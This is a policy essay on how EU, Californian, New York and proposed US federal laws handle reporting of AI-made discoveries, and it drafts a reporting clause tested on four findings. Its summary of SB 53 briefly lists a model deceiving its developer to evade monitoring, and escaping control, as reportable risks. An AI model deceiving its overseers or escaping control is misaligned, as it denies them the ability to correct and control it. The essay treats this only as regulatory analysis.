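The duties for general-purpose models are closer to capability monitoring. Suppliers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ computing operations in training, must evaluate them and report serious incidents such as deaths or major disruption to critical infrastructure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also signed a code of practice that commits them to sending the AI Office a report on each model's capabilities and risks. A company could cite a discovery in that report as evidence of what the model can do, but it could also rely on test scores and leave the discovery out. The separate code on labelling AI-generated content is voluntary, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, and doesn't deal with discoveries either.

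### Incidents and internal risks in California and New York

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", defined as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A specialised system that proposes drugs or searches for new materials doesn't meet this definition, regardless of how many discoveries it makes.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is death or injury caused by theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The second is death or injury caused by loss of control over the model. The third is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If criminals killed people with an attack that a model had discovered, the developer might have to report the deaths but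 would not have had to report the discovery.

Large developers, with revenues above $500 million, must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This is the most promising duty in force, because it covers unreleased models. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the model must either give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. Helping a person break encryption isn't on the list, so a company could submit an honest summary without mentioning that its model had found a weakness in widely used cryptography.

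California's lawmakers seem to have wanted broader reporting than their law requires. They wrote in their findings that reporting lets the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, but most of the reporting triggers they chose apply only after somebody has been hurt.

A company must publish a report when it releases a frontier model, but the report doesn't have to cover discoveries. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it doesn't count as release. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they keep the unredacted text for five years.

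New York copied most of these definitions, but its law, unlike California's, lets the new office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency (section 1429). The law's examples concern incidents and safety plans, but the list is open-ended, so the office could probably require reports of discoveries without a new statute. However, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, doubts that a state financial regulator could oversee Californian software companies as rigorously as the federal Department of Commerce. New York exempts academic AI research at its accredited universities, so any duty to report discoveries would fall mostly on companies.

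### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering discoveries. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in a House committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first.

The bill would require developers to report theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. It also adds cyber weapons to the definition of catastrophic risk, where a model gives help that isn't publicly available. A developer whose model had found a way into widely used software would therefore have much more reason to mention this in its internal-risk summary than under Californian law. But the developer would still only have to summarise a risk assessment, so it would have nothing to send about a finding it hadn't assessed.

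One clause of the bill fits the way Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. If a company, for security reasons, gives a model only to partners bound by confidentiality, it could delay its public report but would have to send the report to Commerce by the time the partners get access. The largest developers would also have to give licensed outside auditors access to unredacted records. The auditors would report to Commerce at least every six months. The bill doesn't require them to look for discoveries, but they could come across some in the records.

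On 16 October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) reports that outside evaluators would certify themselves, and that Commerce would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. None of the duties Hashim describes concerns discoveries, although the draft addresses the risks of AI systems that do AI research.

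The draft matters here mainly because it would override state laws on frontier AI, including New York's, and so remove the power to add reporting duties by regulation. Hashim also objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has defended common federal standards for publishing test results and reporting incidents. In the statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he also promised to revise the language on state laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, attributes the change to criticism from safety advocates.

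Semafor reported that Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune have been working on a bill about catastrophic risks, though its text was not yet public. Cruz described the risks as biological or nuclear. A bill limited to those risks would not cover the discoveries AI systems have made so far in software, cryptography and mathematics.

### Why the FDA looks at the drug

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence for its decisions about whether a drug is safe, effective and well made. The draft explicitly excludes drug discovery, and even final FDA guidance is a recommendation, not a binding rule.

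Suppose the company in the patent example takes molecule 417 to the FDA. The agency will want the same laboratory, manufacturing and trial data whether a chemist or a model proposed the molecule. If the molecule damages the liver, the trials are much more likely to reveal this than any account of how the company found the molecule. Similarly, a proof assistant can check whether a proof is correct regardless of where the proof came from.

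The draft applies when a model's output is part of the evidence. One of its examples is a model that predicts which patients can safely go home after taking a drug with a dangerous side effect. The company would have to define the question the model is used to answer, then judge how heavily the decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Riskier uses would need stronger evidence that the model works.

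This division makes sense for an agency that protects patients, but it leaves a gap in the public's knowledge. The FDA sees nearly every new drug before it is sold in the United States, and could find out how many of them AI proposed by adding one question to its forms. Unlike patent examiners, its reviewers would have no reason to hold the answer against the applicant. But a rival trying to invalidate the patent would have a reason to use the answer, and could demand the form in a lawsuit, so companies would probably answer very cautiously.

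### The case for a confidential report

The FDA can wait for trials because nobody may sell the drug until they are over, but a government worried about dangerous AI capabilities has no such waiting period. A critical safety incident may happen months after a model gains the capability behind it. A discovery can reveal the capability earlier, especially if the model is unreleased and outsiders can't test it. Anthropic's public ledger shows some of what its models find, but it doesn't identify the model that found each flaw.

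A confidential report would avoid some of the problems that have weakened public credit. It would bring a company no publicity, so the company would have less reason to exaggerate, and competitors wouldn't see it. California already has a secure channel for internal-risk summaries, restricts access to staff who need them, and exempts them from its public records law. A state could ask for reports of discoveries through the same channel without creating a new agency.

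Voluntary reporting works only when companies are willing to report. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their cryptographic findings before announcing them in December, but another developer might not have done so. Bullock notes that xAI meets California's publication duty with a bare, general description of its safety practices, and that the state has no realistic way to make it write a better one.

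President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their safety tests, including tests of how well a model could find and exploit software flaws. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Bullock describes a 2026 order by the Trump administration that calls for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' offensive cyber skills before release. Both orders concern tests, so the government would not necessarily learn from either what a model found during ordinary research.

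An older law, the Atomic Energy Act, does cover discoveries themselves. Cimino cited it as a precedent for overriding state law when defending Anthropic's draft. The Act obliges anyone who makes a discovery useful for producing or using nuclear material, or for atomic weapons, to report it to the federal government within 180 days, unless they apply for a patent in that time. The duty applies even if nobody has been harmed. Congress specified the subject of the discoveries, which is easier to recognise than their importance. AI systems make discoveries across fields, so lawmakers writing a similar rule for AI would have to choose which subjects to cover.

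### Objections to a discovery report

Testing measures a model more directly than a list of discoveries does, because every model faces the same tasks. A list also depends on which problems a company chose and how much it spent on them, so a company with a weaker model and a larger budget could have the longer list. But a test covers only what its designers thought to include, and nobody had included an attack on HAWK because nobody knew that one existed.

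A threshold for "notable" discoveries is harder to define than one for computing power. A developer can count the computing operations used in training and know whether the total has passed 10²⁶, but there is no such measure of whether a discovery is notable. Under SB 53, officials who review the law's definitions each year must consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer falls within them. Outsiders should also be able to verify whether a discovery meets a reporting threshold.

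Developers could also control the timing. SB 53 lets a large developer replace the quarterly schedule for summaries with another "reasonable" one by informing the state in writing. New York and the FRONTIER Act require the agency to agree to the change. If the reporting period starts when a company confirms a result, the company can delay reporting by delaying confirmation. Most of the suspected flaws on Anthropic's dashboard were still waiting for review in November, probably because reviewers are scarce, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could create the same backlog on purpose.

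Confidential reports can leak too, and they may have many readers. California may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could choose to receive both incident reports and the internal-risk summaries. A report on a cryptographic attack should therefore include a hash commitment to the method instead of the method itself.

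### A threshold clause, tested on four findings

A clause that follows the Atomic Energy Act in naming subjects might read:

> A frontier developer shall report to the Office any result that its staff obtained with a substantive contribution from one of its models, released or unreleased, if the result (a) reduces by a factor of at least 1,000 the expected work of the best published attack on a cryptographic scheme that a national standards body has adopted or is evaluating, or (b) settles a question that a published work described as open at least ten years earlier. The developer shall report the result within 30 days of having reasonable grounds to believe it correct.

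Outsiders could check both conditions once a result became public. Applied to findings from 2026, the clause gives these answers:

| Finding | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the HAWK signature scheme | Yes | NIST was evaluating HAWK, and the work fell by a factor of about 67 million for the smallest version |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Yes | An Anthropic employee found it with Claude, and the question had been open since 1859 |
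| Proof that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros obey the hypothesis, up from 41.6% | No | It improved a known result without settling the question |
| FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found and exploited | No | It was a software flaw, and neither condition covers those |

The clause would have given officials some information that the public lacks. The HAWK report would have been due weeks before Anthropic published the attack, and the Riemann report could have included the version of Claude, if the form had a field for it.

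Missing the result on the zeta function's zeros matters because it came about three months before the full proof and so gave better early warning. Extending the clause to improved bounds would cover it, but also a great many routine papers, since mathematicians improve bounds all the time. The clause would then need to set a minimum size of improvement for each branch of mathematics, and no outsider could apply that without expert help.

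Adding software flaws to the clause would produce too many reports, since Anthropic alone has reported thousands of flaws. The clause could cover only flaws for which a model built a working exploit without human direction, which would include the FreeBSD flaw. Companies would then have to decide what counts as direction, which was already open to dispute in Anthropic's AES attack.

People who weren't briefed can't tell whether the clause would have covered the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December, because the size of the improvement is secret. If the improvement was smaller than a factor of 1,000 but the weaknesses affected encryption in daily use, the clause would have missed the findings that mattered most to the public.

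A company could also avoid reporting a result by splitting it. Suppose its model makes an attack 1,024 times faster. The company first publishes a version that is 32 times faster, which isn't reportable, and this becomes the best published attack. The full version is then only 32 times faster than the best published attack, so it isn't reportable either. Comparing each result with the best attack published a year earlier would prevent this, unless the company spread the work over several years.

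### A fixed number of discoveries per quarter

Many of these difficulties come from having a threshold. A regulator could instead require each large developer to list, in its quarterly summary, the five most significant results its staff obtained with its models. For each, the developer would state which model was used, what people contributed, the cost and roughly how many attempts failed. Every developer would have something to report every quarter, so a regulator would notice an empty form. Developers would gain nothing by splitting a result, because the parts would be considered for the same five places. The result on the zeta function's zeros would very probably have made Anthropic's list.

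The developer would still choose the five, and could leave out the most alarming one. That would carry some risk, because a later paper might reveal that the company already knew the result. SB 53 protects employees who assess safety risks and who tell the state about a serious danger, but only if the danger meets the law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. Bullock found the federal protection in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act even weaker, because it covered only people who reported a breach of federal law. It would not have covered someone who reported only an alarming discovery, because making one breaks no law.

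Developers' candor in these lists would also depend on who received them. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. The FRONTIER Act would send developers' reports to the same department. A developer that expects a frank report to lead to a model's withdrawal will describe its discoveries as modestly as it can.

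The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, is part of NIST and has no regulatory powers. It would probably receive more candid reports than a regulator would, and it could use them to design better tests. The draft that Bullock reviewed would have moved the centre out of NIST and put it in charge of the rules for developers, giving companies the same reason to withhold information from it as from any other regulator.
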